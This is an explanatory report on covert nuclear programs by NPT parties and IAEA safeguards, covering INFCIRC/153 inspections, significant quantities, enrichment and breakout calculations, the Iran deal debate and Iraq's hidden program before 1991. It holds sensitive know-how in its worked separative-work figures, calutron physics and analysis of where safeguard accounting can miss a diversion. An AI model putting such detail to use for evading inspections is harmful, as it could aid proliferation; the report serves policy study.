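# Covert nuclear programs by NPT parties and the evolution of IAEA safeguards

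## The treaty and its inspectors before 1991

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) may join it and keep their weapons. Every other party promises never to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization in Vienna founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that these parties keep their promise. These checks are called safeguards.

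Most parties have given the inspectors little trouble. Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran each joined the treaty, agreed to admit inspectors and hid nuclear work from them. Romania, South Korea and Egypt left smaller experiments out of their reports. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed this record to judge whether states could verify an agreement on artificial intelligence, and concluded that the early safeguards system had repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. It missed them largely because of the rules that states wrote around 1970 and the way the agency applied them.

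### The bargain

Four of the treaty's eleven articles make up the bargain relevant to this report. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

Under Article II, a state without nuclear weapons agrees not to receive them from anyone, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. Under Article III, it must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all the peaceful nuclear activities it controls, wherever they are. It must negotiate a safeguards agreement with the agency and bring it into force within eighteen months of the start of talks.

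As a reward for joining, Article IV preserves the parties' "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Parties able to help others do this promise to do so. The article does not exclude the most sensitive plants from this right. Carl Robichaud, who ran grant programs on nuclear security, wrote in Asterisk that a state can therefore honor all its obligations and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

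Article X allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, with a statement of those events, but it judges for itself whether they justify withdrawal. Its safeguards agreement under the NPT lasts only as long as it remains a party, so inspections under that agreement end when it leaves. On paper, a state could therefore build up nuclear material under inspection, give notice, and three months later keep the material, free of the treaty and its inspections.

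### Two routes to weapons material

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Obtaining either one is harder than designing or assembling the bomb, so both the treaty's supporters and its violators have concentrated on the material.

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment, now usually done in fast-spinning centrifuges, raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium with less than 5% uranium-235. Uranium with 20% or more is called highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium has about 90%. The same kind of machine can enrich uranium to all of these levels, which makes inspection difficult because a plant that makes reactor fuel could also make bomb material.

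Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, so any country that runs a uranium-fueled reactor produces some. To extract it, the country must dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically. This process, called reprocessing, also has a civilian purpose, since some reactors can burn the recovered plutonium.

Both materials are suited to inspection because they are rare and emit radiation, as Baker points out. The IAEA (1983), in a booklet for general readers, added that accounting for nuclear material is much easier than keeping track of poison gas or bacteria. The founders of the system therefore chose to track the material. As a result, a workshop that made centrifuge parts but held no uranium lay outside the routine system until the Additional Protocol of 1997 brought such manufacturing into it.

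### How the audit works

A committee open to every IAEA member negotiated the standard terms in 1970 and 1971. The IAEA published them as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153 after its number in the agency's series of information circulars. An agreement on these terms is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its stated objective is the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The agency later set numerical values for "timely" and "significant".

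Within thirty days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, the state sends the agency an initial report listing all the nuclear material the agreement covers. Uranium still in mines or ore-processing plants does not count, and the full procedures begin once the material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The state also gives the agency design information on its facilities, and the agency sends inspectors to check that each one matches its description.

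From then on the method resembles bookkeeping. The agency and the state divide each facility into "material balance areas", and the operator records everything that enters or leaves them. Once in a while the operator stops and measures what is physically there. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a plant starts the period with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships out 180. The books should now show 520. If the physical count comes to 518.5, the "material unaccounted for" is 1.5 kilograms:

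material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Some discrepancy is normal in a plant that handles powders, liquids and gases, because residue sticks to pipes and every scale has an error. Inspectors have to decide whether the discrepancy is too large to be explained by measurement error. INFCIRC/153 therefore defines the technical conclusion of the inspectors' work as the amount of material unaccounted for in each area over a given period, with its limits of accuracy.

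Inspectors verify the operator's figures by comparing the reports with the plant's own records, making independent measurements, and obtaining duplicate samples for analysis. Between visits, seals on containers and cameras in storage halls preserve what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, so inspectors do not have to remeasure material that nobody has touched.

The agreement also limits the agency's inspections. On routine inspections, its staff may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance with the state. They may spend an average of at most fifty inspector-days a year on each reactor, though the agency may shift days from one of the state's reactors to another. The agency may make at most one routine inspection a year of a small holding, which for plutonium means up to five kilograms. It gives 24 hours' notice for the more sensitive plants and a week for the others, though it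 may make some visits unannounced. A state may reject an individual inspector and may have its officials accompany the rest.

### Correct, but complete?

If a state declares 500 kilograms of uranium, this kind of audit can establish whether 500 kilograms are there. Specialists call this the correctness of the declaration. It is much harder to establish whether the state has declared everything it should have, which they call completeness. Inspectors have no ledger to compare with a secret plant's stock and no strategic points to visit there.

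Before 1991 the IAEA hardly tested whether states' declarations were complete. Laura Rockwood worked in its legal office from 1985 to 2013 and was responsible for the legal side of safeguards. Her paper *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes two decades in which inspectors worked facility by facility. They looked for undeclared production inside declared sites, especially research reactors, but did not try to find out whether the state had nuclear material anywhere else.

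In her view this was a habit, not a legal limit. Paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 gives the agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all material in all peaceful activities. The drafting committee rejected one government's proposal to limit inspections to what the state had reported. Paragraph 73 also allows the agency to make a special inspection if it considers the information from the state, including the results of routine visits, inadequate for its task. A special inspection may go beyond the agreed strategic points.

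Special inspections were a weaker tool than they first appear. Under paragraph 77, the agency must consult the state beforehand, and inspectors obtain the extra access "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute goes to the agency's Board of Governors or to arbitration, unless the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, in which case the state must grant it without delay. The agency also needs a reason to suspect an undeclared place before it can request a visit, and inspectors who see only declared buildings seldom find one. Paragraph 73 mentions the state's own information and the results of routine inspections, but not satellite pictures or tips from other governments.

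Some lawyers reject Rockwood's reading. *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, argues that the IAEA has no authority under these agreements to look for undeclared material, and that its officials and member states understood this for twenty years. There is evidence that many of them did. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in 1981, Americans who had recently served as IAEA inspectors said publicly that they could verify only what Iraq had declared. According to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997), remarks like these led to a detailed history of the negotiations, meant to establish what the drafters had intended. This history was the best evidence against the narrow reading, but the US arms control agency, which had it by 1984, classified it and released it only in 1996. It is also slanted, since American participants in the talks wrote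 it, as Carlson (2022) notes in *IAEA safeguards*, though participants from other countries reviewed it.

The wording seems to support Rockwood, while the practice supports her critics. The legal answer hardly mattered to the states that cheated in those years, because they had little reason to fear a power that inspectors believed they did not have. The agency's public statements reflected this practice. Its 1983 booklet described Iraq at the time of the Israeli raid as a party that "was abiding by its safeguards obligations", and called the inspections planned for the reactor more than adequate to detect a diversion, but inspectors could not vouch for anything beyond the sites that Iraq had shown them.

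### Why states wanted it this way

Governments had reasons for limiting what inspectors could do, and they wrote several of them into the texts. Article III of the NPT requires that safeguards avoid hampering economic or technological development. INFCIRC/153 repeats this requirement and adds that the agency must not interfere unduly in the running of plants, must protect commercial and industrial secrets, and may request only "the minimum amount of information" it needs. It also limits routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards.

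Cost and trade secrets were major concerns because the main burden of safeguards fell on industrial countries without nuclear weapons. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, Japan and the non-nuclear-weapon members of the European Community objected in 1967 to a provision that put safeguards on such states alone. The dispute later led the United States to open civilian plants of its own to the IAEA, under an agreement signed in 1977. Baker finds that cost, trade secrets and the wish to protect national sovereignty affected nuclear arms control generally, but warns that published accounts leave out much of what negotiators said to each other.

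Before the NPT, the agency inspected particular items, such as a reactor that one country had sold to another. Rockwood (2013), in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, explains that these older agreements carried over the broad right of access to all relevant places, persons and data in the agency's founding Statute. The NPT agreements extended safeguards from single items to everything a country had, but states accepted this on condition that routine access be limited to the strategic points. Most of them probably had no intention of cheating, and saw each additional power for the inspectors as a burden with no benefit.

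The discovery of Iraq's hidden program in 1991 prompted the IAEA's Board of Governors to affirm, in February 1992, that checking the completeness of states' declarations was part of the agency's task under the existing agreements.

### From an inspector's doubt to the Security Council

The IAEA can establish facts and report them, but it cannot impose sanctions or authorize force. Its Statute and INFCIRC/153 set out the procedure. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff and sends the report to the Board of Governors, a body of member governments that currently has 35 seats. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct it at once and must report the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The agency can also cut off its assistance and suspend the state's membership rights. The Security Council decides on sanctions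 or force, and each of the five recognized nuclear powers has a veto there.

Inspectors rarely find proof of diversion. More often they find a missing document or an inconsistent measurement, and the agency then asks the state for explanations and further access. If these do not settle the matter, paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153 allows the Board to demand any action it judges essential and urgent for verification. Paragraph 19 allows it to report the state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

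The double negative in paragraph 19 is deliberate. Carlson, drawing on the negotiating history, explains that the drafters doubted anyone could ever prove diversion and wanted the Board to be able to act on unresolved suspicion. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Carlson considers the balance of probabilities the appropriate standard, and argues that an undeclared enrichment or reprocessing plant would normally meet it. A state can also be in non-compliance for blocking inspectors, even without any finding about where its material went.

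There is no agreed definition of non-compliance, so the Board has considerable discretion. It made no findings of non-compliance in the first two decades after the NPT came into force. By June 2022 it had reported six states to the Security Council: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). It reported Romania and Libya for information only. South Korea and Egypt had also failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered these breaches very serious but did not find either state in non-compliance.

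## How much warning inspections should give

INFCIRC/153 put no numbers on "timely" detection or "significant quantities". The IAEA asked a panel of technical experts, its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, to quantify them. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the physicist Thomas Cochran (2005) traces the agency's numbers to values the panel proposed in 1977. The panel offered them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms.

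### The agency's yardsticks

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This amount allows for material lost in processing, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

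The agency decides what counts as timely by estimating the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the necessary workshops, practised on dummy parts, and made and tested everything in the weapon except the nuclear core. It leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the device. The IAEA set out the resulting timeliness goals in the 2001 edition of the Glossary, and the 2022 edition still ties the frequency of inspections to them.

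| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxides and other compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for separated plutonium | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
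| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

The agency may accept longer intervals in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

Inspectors cannot measure every container at every visit, so the agency also chooses how likely a check should be to catch a diversion. In 2001 it used 90% for a "high" probability and 20% for a "low" one; the 2022 edition adds a middle level of 50%. Unlike the conversion times, these are choices about effort and do not come from any physical estimate. They determine how many items inspectors sample:

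n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a store holds 100 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, so a state would have to empty four. Inspectors must measure 44 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, but only six for a 20% chance. The real chance is somewhat lower, because an instrument may fail to recognize a falsified can.

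Even if each inspection has only a 20% chance of detecting a diversion, a state that left the empty cans in place would have about a one in three chance of going undetected through five independent inspections. The agency relies on such odds to deter diversion, but admits that the deterrent effect is essentially impossible to quantify.

### Objections to the numbers

Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. They estimated that a designer with modest skills could get a 20-kiloton explosion, somewhat larger than Hiroshima's, from 6 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium or 16 of highly enriched uranium. A highly skilled designer could get one kiloton from 1 kilogram of plutonium or 2.5 of uranium. A 1995 NRDC paper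 cites a Wall Street Journal article from August 1994 whose headline reported that the IAEA itself thought its plutonium threshold was too high. The threshold is still 8 kilograms.

The agency's figures are easier to defend for a state building its first weapon. The Arms Control Association argued in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) that Iran, which has never built or tested a nuclear device, would probably need at least one significant quantity. Most states that inspectors worry about are in the same position. The figure for low-enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of uranium-235, has a different weakness. Cochran calculated that this amount, in uranium enriched to 20%, would yield about three significant quantities of weapons-grade material after further enrichment.

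Cochran accepted the agency's shortest conversion times. By his reconstruction, the Los Alamos laboratory made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in July 1945, which fits the agency's estimate of 7–10 days for metal. But the one-month detection goal puzzled him, because a state that already had metal could finish the parts well before inspectors were due to notice. He also thought that even detection within days would leave no time for diplomacy, or for the agency's staff to report to the Board and the Board to the Security Council. He noted that inspections were in any case less frequent than the goals required, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted. He proposed forbidding non-nuclear-weapon states to hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or to run enrichment or large reprocessing plants. Few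 of those states would accept this, given the "inalienable right" in Article IV of the NPT.

Plants that handle plutonium in bulk pose a further difficulty. A large reprocessing plant might separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The agency expects an uncertainty of about 1% in its accounting for that material, or 80 kilograms, which is ten significant quantities. An annual audit could not distinguish the loss of one bomb's worth from measurement error. Cochran concluded that, without an informer, a state could take a significant quantity from a plant of this size in about a month with little risk of detection. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, the physicist Marvin Miller thought it reasonable to judge the agency's performance by its detection goals. If the goals are only planning guidelines, as the 1977 panel intended, missing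 them at such a plant is a less serious failure, but the goals also provide less assurance.

### Known sites and secret ones

All of these goals apply to places that inspectors already visit. The agency sets them for each facility, so that it can conclude that nobody removed a significant quantity from it during the year. Its planners now also analyze whole "acquisition paths", in which a state might, for example, divert declared used fuel and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden workshop. Inspectors have a chance of catching that diversion because the fuel is declared. If the whole path is secret, they have no known site or material to check every month or every year.

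Specialists distinguish two ways of cheating. Gary Samore, a former White House official, describes breakout as a dash to produce weapons-grade uranium at declared enrichment plants while trying to delay detection and the international reaction. In a sneakout, the state produces the material at secret sites. "Breakout time" usually means the time needed to make enough material for one bomb, though "breakout" can also mean a state's withdrawal from the NPT, as Henderson (2021) notes in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*.

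In *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a committee of the US National Academies set breakout aside because an open diversion would itself give the warning that monitoring is meant to provide. The committee judged that safeguards should detect any significant covert diversion from declared sites, and it considered secret stocks and secret production the largest challenge.

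### How long enrichment takes

Breakout time for a uranium program depends mainly on how much enrichment remains and how many centrifuges are available. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU), which combine the amount of uranium processed with the degree of separation achieved.

An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product, with more uranium-235, and a waste stream, called tails, with less. Let P, F and T be the kilograms of product, feed and tails, and p, f and t the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Since no uranium disappears,

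F = P × (p − t) / (f − t), and T = F − P

The separative work is then

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The function V assigns a value to a kilogram of uranium at each concentration. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets purer in either direction.

Making 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235), with tails of 0.3%, requires 5,456 kilograms of feed and leaves 5,431 kilograms of tails. The value function is V(0.9) = 1.758 for the product, V(0.003) = 5.771 for the tails and V(0.00711) = 4.869 for the feed, so the enrichment requires about 4,820 separative work units (SWU).

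If the plant instead starts from uranium already at 60% and leaves tails of 20%, it needs only 43.75 kilograms of feed, close to the 43.1 kilograms that Iran held when the Institute for Science and International Security published *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*. The values of the feed and tails are 0.081 and 0.832, and the work is about 56 SWU, or little more than 1% of the first figure. Nearly all the work of enrichment is done at the start, in processing tonnes of dilute uranium.

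The formula also reproduces Cochran's figure of 5,422 SWU for 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93.5%, with tails of 0.25%. Like many analysts, he counted 25 kilograms of uranium as enough for a bomb. Strictly, a significant quantity contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. That is 27.8 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, which takes about 5,360 SWU to produce in the natural-uranium example.

Enrichment time is the separative work required divided by the output of the machines. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Heinonen 2015), by a former senior IAEA safeguards official, put the output of Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. With 5,060 machines at the higher rate, enrichment takes eleven and a half months starting from natural uranium and four days starting from 60% uranium. At the lower rate, it takes about fifteen months and five and a half days, respectively.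 These figures ignore breakdowns and the time needed to rearrange the machines. Still, a state with enough 60% uranium could finish enriching, and quite possibly make the metal parts, within the month that the agency's goal allows between inspections.

### The one-year target

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran reached with six powers in 2015, limited Iran to 5,060 working IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, it also capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stock of enriched uranium at the equivalent of 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Before the interim deal of 2013, Iran's breakout time had been two to three months. The Obama administration wanted at least a year, and said that these limits achieved it for the first decade.

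The arithmetic roughly supports this. The permitted stock holds about 203 kilograms of uranium, enough to produce 7.6 of the 25 kilograms needed. If Iran used that stock first and then switched to natural uranium, producing all 25 kilograms would take about 3,900 SWU, or nine to twelve months with 5,060 centrifuges.

The calculation depends on the number of machines staying fixed. One of the main objections in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) is that the US Secretary of State's estimate assumed Iran would expel the inspectors and then bring no extra centrifuges into operation for a year. Iran had about 9,000 idle IR-1s in early 2015, by Heinonen's count. If it could connect 1,000 machines a month during a dash, the breakout time from natural uranium would fall from eleven and a half months to under seven. The speed at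 which Iran could reinstall machines therefore mattered almost as much as the number it was running.

The one-year breakout time was also temporary. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated in *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* that it would fall to about ten weeks in year 13 of the deal and below three weeks by year 16, even if Iran complied fully.

Washington wanted a breakout time of a year because it thought that would leave enough time to detect a violation, the Washington Institute reported during the talks. Richard Nephew, who had been on the American negotiating team, wrote for Brookings (2015) that breakout time had become one of the most important criteria for the deal. He defended the result on that measure, but allowed that reasonable people could disagree about whether breakout was a realistic risk to base policy on.

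Many doubted that Iran would race to build a bomb at its declared sites. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* noted that US intelligence agencies judged Iran more likely to use secret plants if it decided to build a weapon. A state that breaks out at a declared site reveals its intentions before it has a bomb. The Brookings analysis *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* pointed out that such a state would end up with one untested device, which is more likely to invite an attack than deter one. By the count of the Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group, only North Korea had ever broken out to build a bomb.

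A cap on the declared stock also makes sneakout harder, because declared uranium can feed a secret plant. In Cochran's table, producing a bomb's worth takes 5,422 SWU, but only 1,769 if the plant starts from 4% uranium, which is typical of power-reactor fuel, and 894 if it also accepts richer tails. The secret plant can shrink in proportion, and a small plant is easier to hide. The breakout figure does not measure how much harder the cap makes sneakout.

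Some critics objected that the figure made the danger look closer than it was. Responsible Statecraft (2022) stressed that having enough enriched uranium is not the same as having a weapon, and former US officials estimated that the remaining work would take about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two years to build a bomb. But outsiders can hardly observe this later work, so governments that wait for signs of assembly may see none. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that a state can assemble a weapon in small laboratories or dispersed sites, which is why monitoring has long concentrated on the production of material.

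Breakout time also measures only capacity. Between May 2019 and June 2020, after the United States had withdrawn, Iran exceeded the deal's limits and its breakout time fell from about a year to between three and six months. The State Department nevertheless judged in 2020 that Iran was not engaged in key activities for developing a weapon.

The sharpest disagreement was over what governments would do with the warning. Heinonen, former CIA director Michael Hayden and the Iran scholar Ray Takeyh argued in a 2015 article, *The Iran Time Bomb*, that a year's warning might be too short to build international agreement on a response. They thought Iran advanced through small infractions, none serious enough to provoke a crisis. If so, other governments might spend much of the year arguing about whether a dash for a bomb had begun.

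The International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, drew the opposite conclusion from the same doubt. It argued that there was little practical difference between 6, 12 and 24 months because the United States could launch air strikes within days. Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years, and Iran had not rushed to build a bomb. This is a good argument if the response is military. But sanctions take months to agree on and longer to have an effect, so the extra time is much more useful to a government that hopes to avoid a war.

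## Iraq: enrichment beside inspected buildings

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and admitted inspectors about twice a year to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, a few kilometers south of Baghdad. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, and reported nothing wrong. Thorne (1992), a senior safeguards official who led one of the postwar inspections, estimated in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these places took up not much more than a quarter of the site. From 1982, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium elsewhere at Tuwaitha.

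### The reactor Israel bombed

In the 1970s Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France and laboratories from Italy. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it started up.

Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who came to lead Iraq's weapons program, told inspectors ten years after Israel's raid on Osirak that Iraq had obeyed all the rules there and had turned to enrichment because of the raid. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay, two of those inspectors, still regarded Iraq's original intentions as unknown. Jaffar had an obvious motive for blaming Israel, but the dates fit his story, since Iraq set up an office for enrichment research in January 1982, seven months after the raid.

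Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid caused much delay, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli institute INSS, argues that the raid held Iraq back for much longer than technical problems would have.

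They disagree mainly about what Iraq would have done with a working Osirak. If it was going to run the reactor under inspection and extract no plutonium, the raid delayed nothing and gave Saddam Hussein a grievance. If he meant to use it for bombs, the raid set him back by years. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, thought he had sponsored the foreign purchases of the 1970s with weapons in mind. It also found that losing Osirak pushed Iraq into more secret work. Both findings are compatible with Braut-Hegghammer's, because a ruler can want a bomb for years before anyone organizes a program to build it.

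The Osirak raid may also have made outsiders complacent. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that such attacks can drive a program underground and create a false sense of security. *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (Messmer 2024), written when Israel was considering such a strike, cites Osirak as a warning against miscalculation.

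### Magnets, centrifuges and a bomb design

Iraq explored nearly every known enrichment method and put most of its money into the oldest, electromagnetic isotope separation. American engineers had used machines called calutrons to enrich uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb during the Second World War. The United States dropped the method once it had a cheaper one.

A calutron turns a uranium compound into a beam of electrically charged atoms, accelerates the beam with a high voltage and bends it with a magnet. Heavier atoms follow a wider curve. The radius of the curve is

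r = √(2mV/q) / B

where m is the mass of the atom, V the voltage, q the electric charge and B the strength of the magnetic field. Uranium-238 is 1.3% heavier than uranium-235, so its curve is 0.64% wider. If the radius is one meter, as in the larger machines Iraq tested, the two streams are about 13 millimeters apart after half a circle, and separate pockets can catch them.

The drawback of calutrons is their tiny output. Iraqi engineers designed their production machines for 150-milliamp beams, each of which carries about 32 grams of natural uranium a day, including less than a quarter of a gram of uranium-235. Even running continuously without losses, one beam would need about 300 years to collect the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in a significant quantity. A bomb program based on calutrons therefore needs hundreds of beams, enormous magnets and a great deal of electricity.

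Iraq had spare hydroelectric power. At Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad, a Yugoslav firm built a complex to Iraqi specifications, with a hall for 70 separators and 132 one-megawatt transformers beside it. Iraq then used the same plans for a second plant at Ash Sharqat. According to Davis and Kay, Tarmiya could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year at full design performance. *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, by Dillon and Baute, two leaders of the postwar inspections, estimates the two plants' combined capacity at about 20 kilograms a year, enough for one bomb. It adds that feeding the plants with 4% enriched uranium could have more than tripled this. When the war began in January 1991, Tarmiya had eight separators running and 17 being assembled. It had produced about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to 4% on average.

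The centrifuge work was less advanced and relied on foreign help. In August 1987 its staff moved from Tuwaitha to a secret site at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad. They answered directly to Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran military industry. A year later German engineers began bringing them European centrifuge designs. By mid-1990 the Iraqis had built two modern machines and tested one with uranium gas. It achieved about 2 SWU a year. At that rate, producing enough enriched uranium for one bomb from natural uranium would take about 2,500 machines running for a year. Iraq had not yet linked any machines together.

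Work on the bomb itself began in 1987. Iraq started building a center at Al Atheer in August 1988 to develop and produce weapons, while a team at the Al Qa Qaa explosives factory worked on the shaped charges that would compress the uranium core. From January 1989 most of the program went by the cover name Petrochemical Project 3, or PC-3. Dillon and Baute put the program's cost at more than $3 billion, whereas Kay thought the equipment and staff might be worth $5 billion to $10 billion.

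Iraq also cheated inside buildings that inspectors visited. Starting in 1988, it secretly irradiated fuel in its Soviet-built reactor at Tuwaitha, using a fuel bundle meant only for display, and extracted about 3 grams of plutonium. It extracted another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. The total was less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, but the work gave Iraqi chemists practice in reprocessing.

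### The crash program

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its leaders decided not to wait for Tarmiya. Tuwaitha held highly enriched reactor fuel from France and the Soviet Union, all of it under IAEA safeguards. Iraq planned to extract the uranium, enrich some of it further in a cascade of 50 linked centrifuges, and make a single bomb.

Using the reactor fuel made such a small cascade worthwhile. Fifty machines of Iraq's design would have supplied about 100 SWU a year. At that rate, producing enough material for a bomb would have taken nearly 50 years from natural uranium, but only about seven months from uranium already enriched to 60%. Inspectors came only twice a year, so Iraq might have had up to six months before a visit exposed the missing fuel.

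The plan did not get far. The Iraq Survey Group listed problems with the cascade, with recovering uranium from the fuel, and with the weapon design. Inspectors found the fuel intact in May 1991. Iraqi staff had moved the used fuel out of Tuwaitha at the height of the bombing, buried it in pits on farmland, and then readily showed the inspectors where it was.

### How the program came to light

The war exposed Tarmiya partly by luck. Coalition planners suspected it was a centrifuge or missile plant, and an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets into its largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Bombers soon destroyed the site and its twin at Ash Sharqat. They left Rashdiya alone because the coalition had not found it.

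UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire and gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its nuclear material and weapons work. It also gave the IAEA inspection rights that no state would have accepted voluntarily. The agency formed an Action Team that reported directly to its Director General. Iraq at first declared that it had no weapons-usable material. When the agency objected, Iraq listed the sites and material that inspectors already knew about.

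The first inspectors arrived in mid-May and found debris from other buildings spread over parts of Tuwaitha to hide what had gone on there. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, they noticed an electricity supply far too large for that purpose.

As soon as the inspectors left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha. An Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and described a huge project for enriching uranium with magnets. Veterans of the American calutron program studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, and the purpose of the plant became much clearer.

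Another clue came from foreigners whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha as human shields in the months before the war. After their release, American laboratories reportedly found particles of enriched uranium on their clothes. Neither Thorne nor Davis and Kay mention this, and Davis and Kay give much of the credit to the defector, so it is hard to tell how much the particles contributed. The IAEA used the same kind of particle analysis in Iraq and later made it a regular part of safeguards.

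The second team searched for the discs, which turned out to be calutron magnets. On 23 June Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out of a military site at Abu Ghraib, and the site was empty when the officials opened it three days later. On 28 June the team arrived without warning at an army transport compound near Fallujah. The guards refused to let the inspectors in but allowed some of them to climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks driving out the back. Other team members made a 30-kilometer detour, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Iraqi security men fired shots and searched them, but the film survived.

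International pressure then forced Iraq to make a third declaration on 7 July. Iraq admitted to magnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment, and to separating plutonium. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. It continued to deny that any of this was for weapons.

Documents disproved the denial. On 23 September inspectors acting on American intelligence raided a building in central Baghdad and found trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials seized the papers and returned most of them hours later, after removing the reports on weapons work. But team members had hidden a few documents in their clothes, including a progress report that identified Al Atheer as the place where Iraq was developing its bomb. The next day the team found procurement and personnel records in another building and refused to give them up. Iraqi forces held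 the inspectors in a parking lot for four days before letting them leave with the papers. In October Iraq admitted to research on weapons and acknowledged the purpose of Al Atheer. Kelley, a former deputy leader of the Action Team, estimated in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that about 90% of the inspectors on these raids were American.

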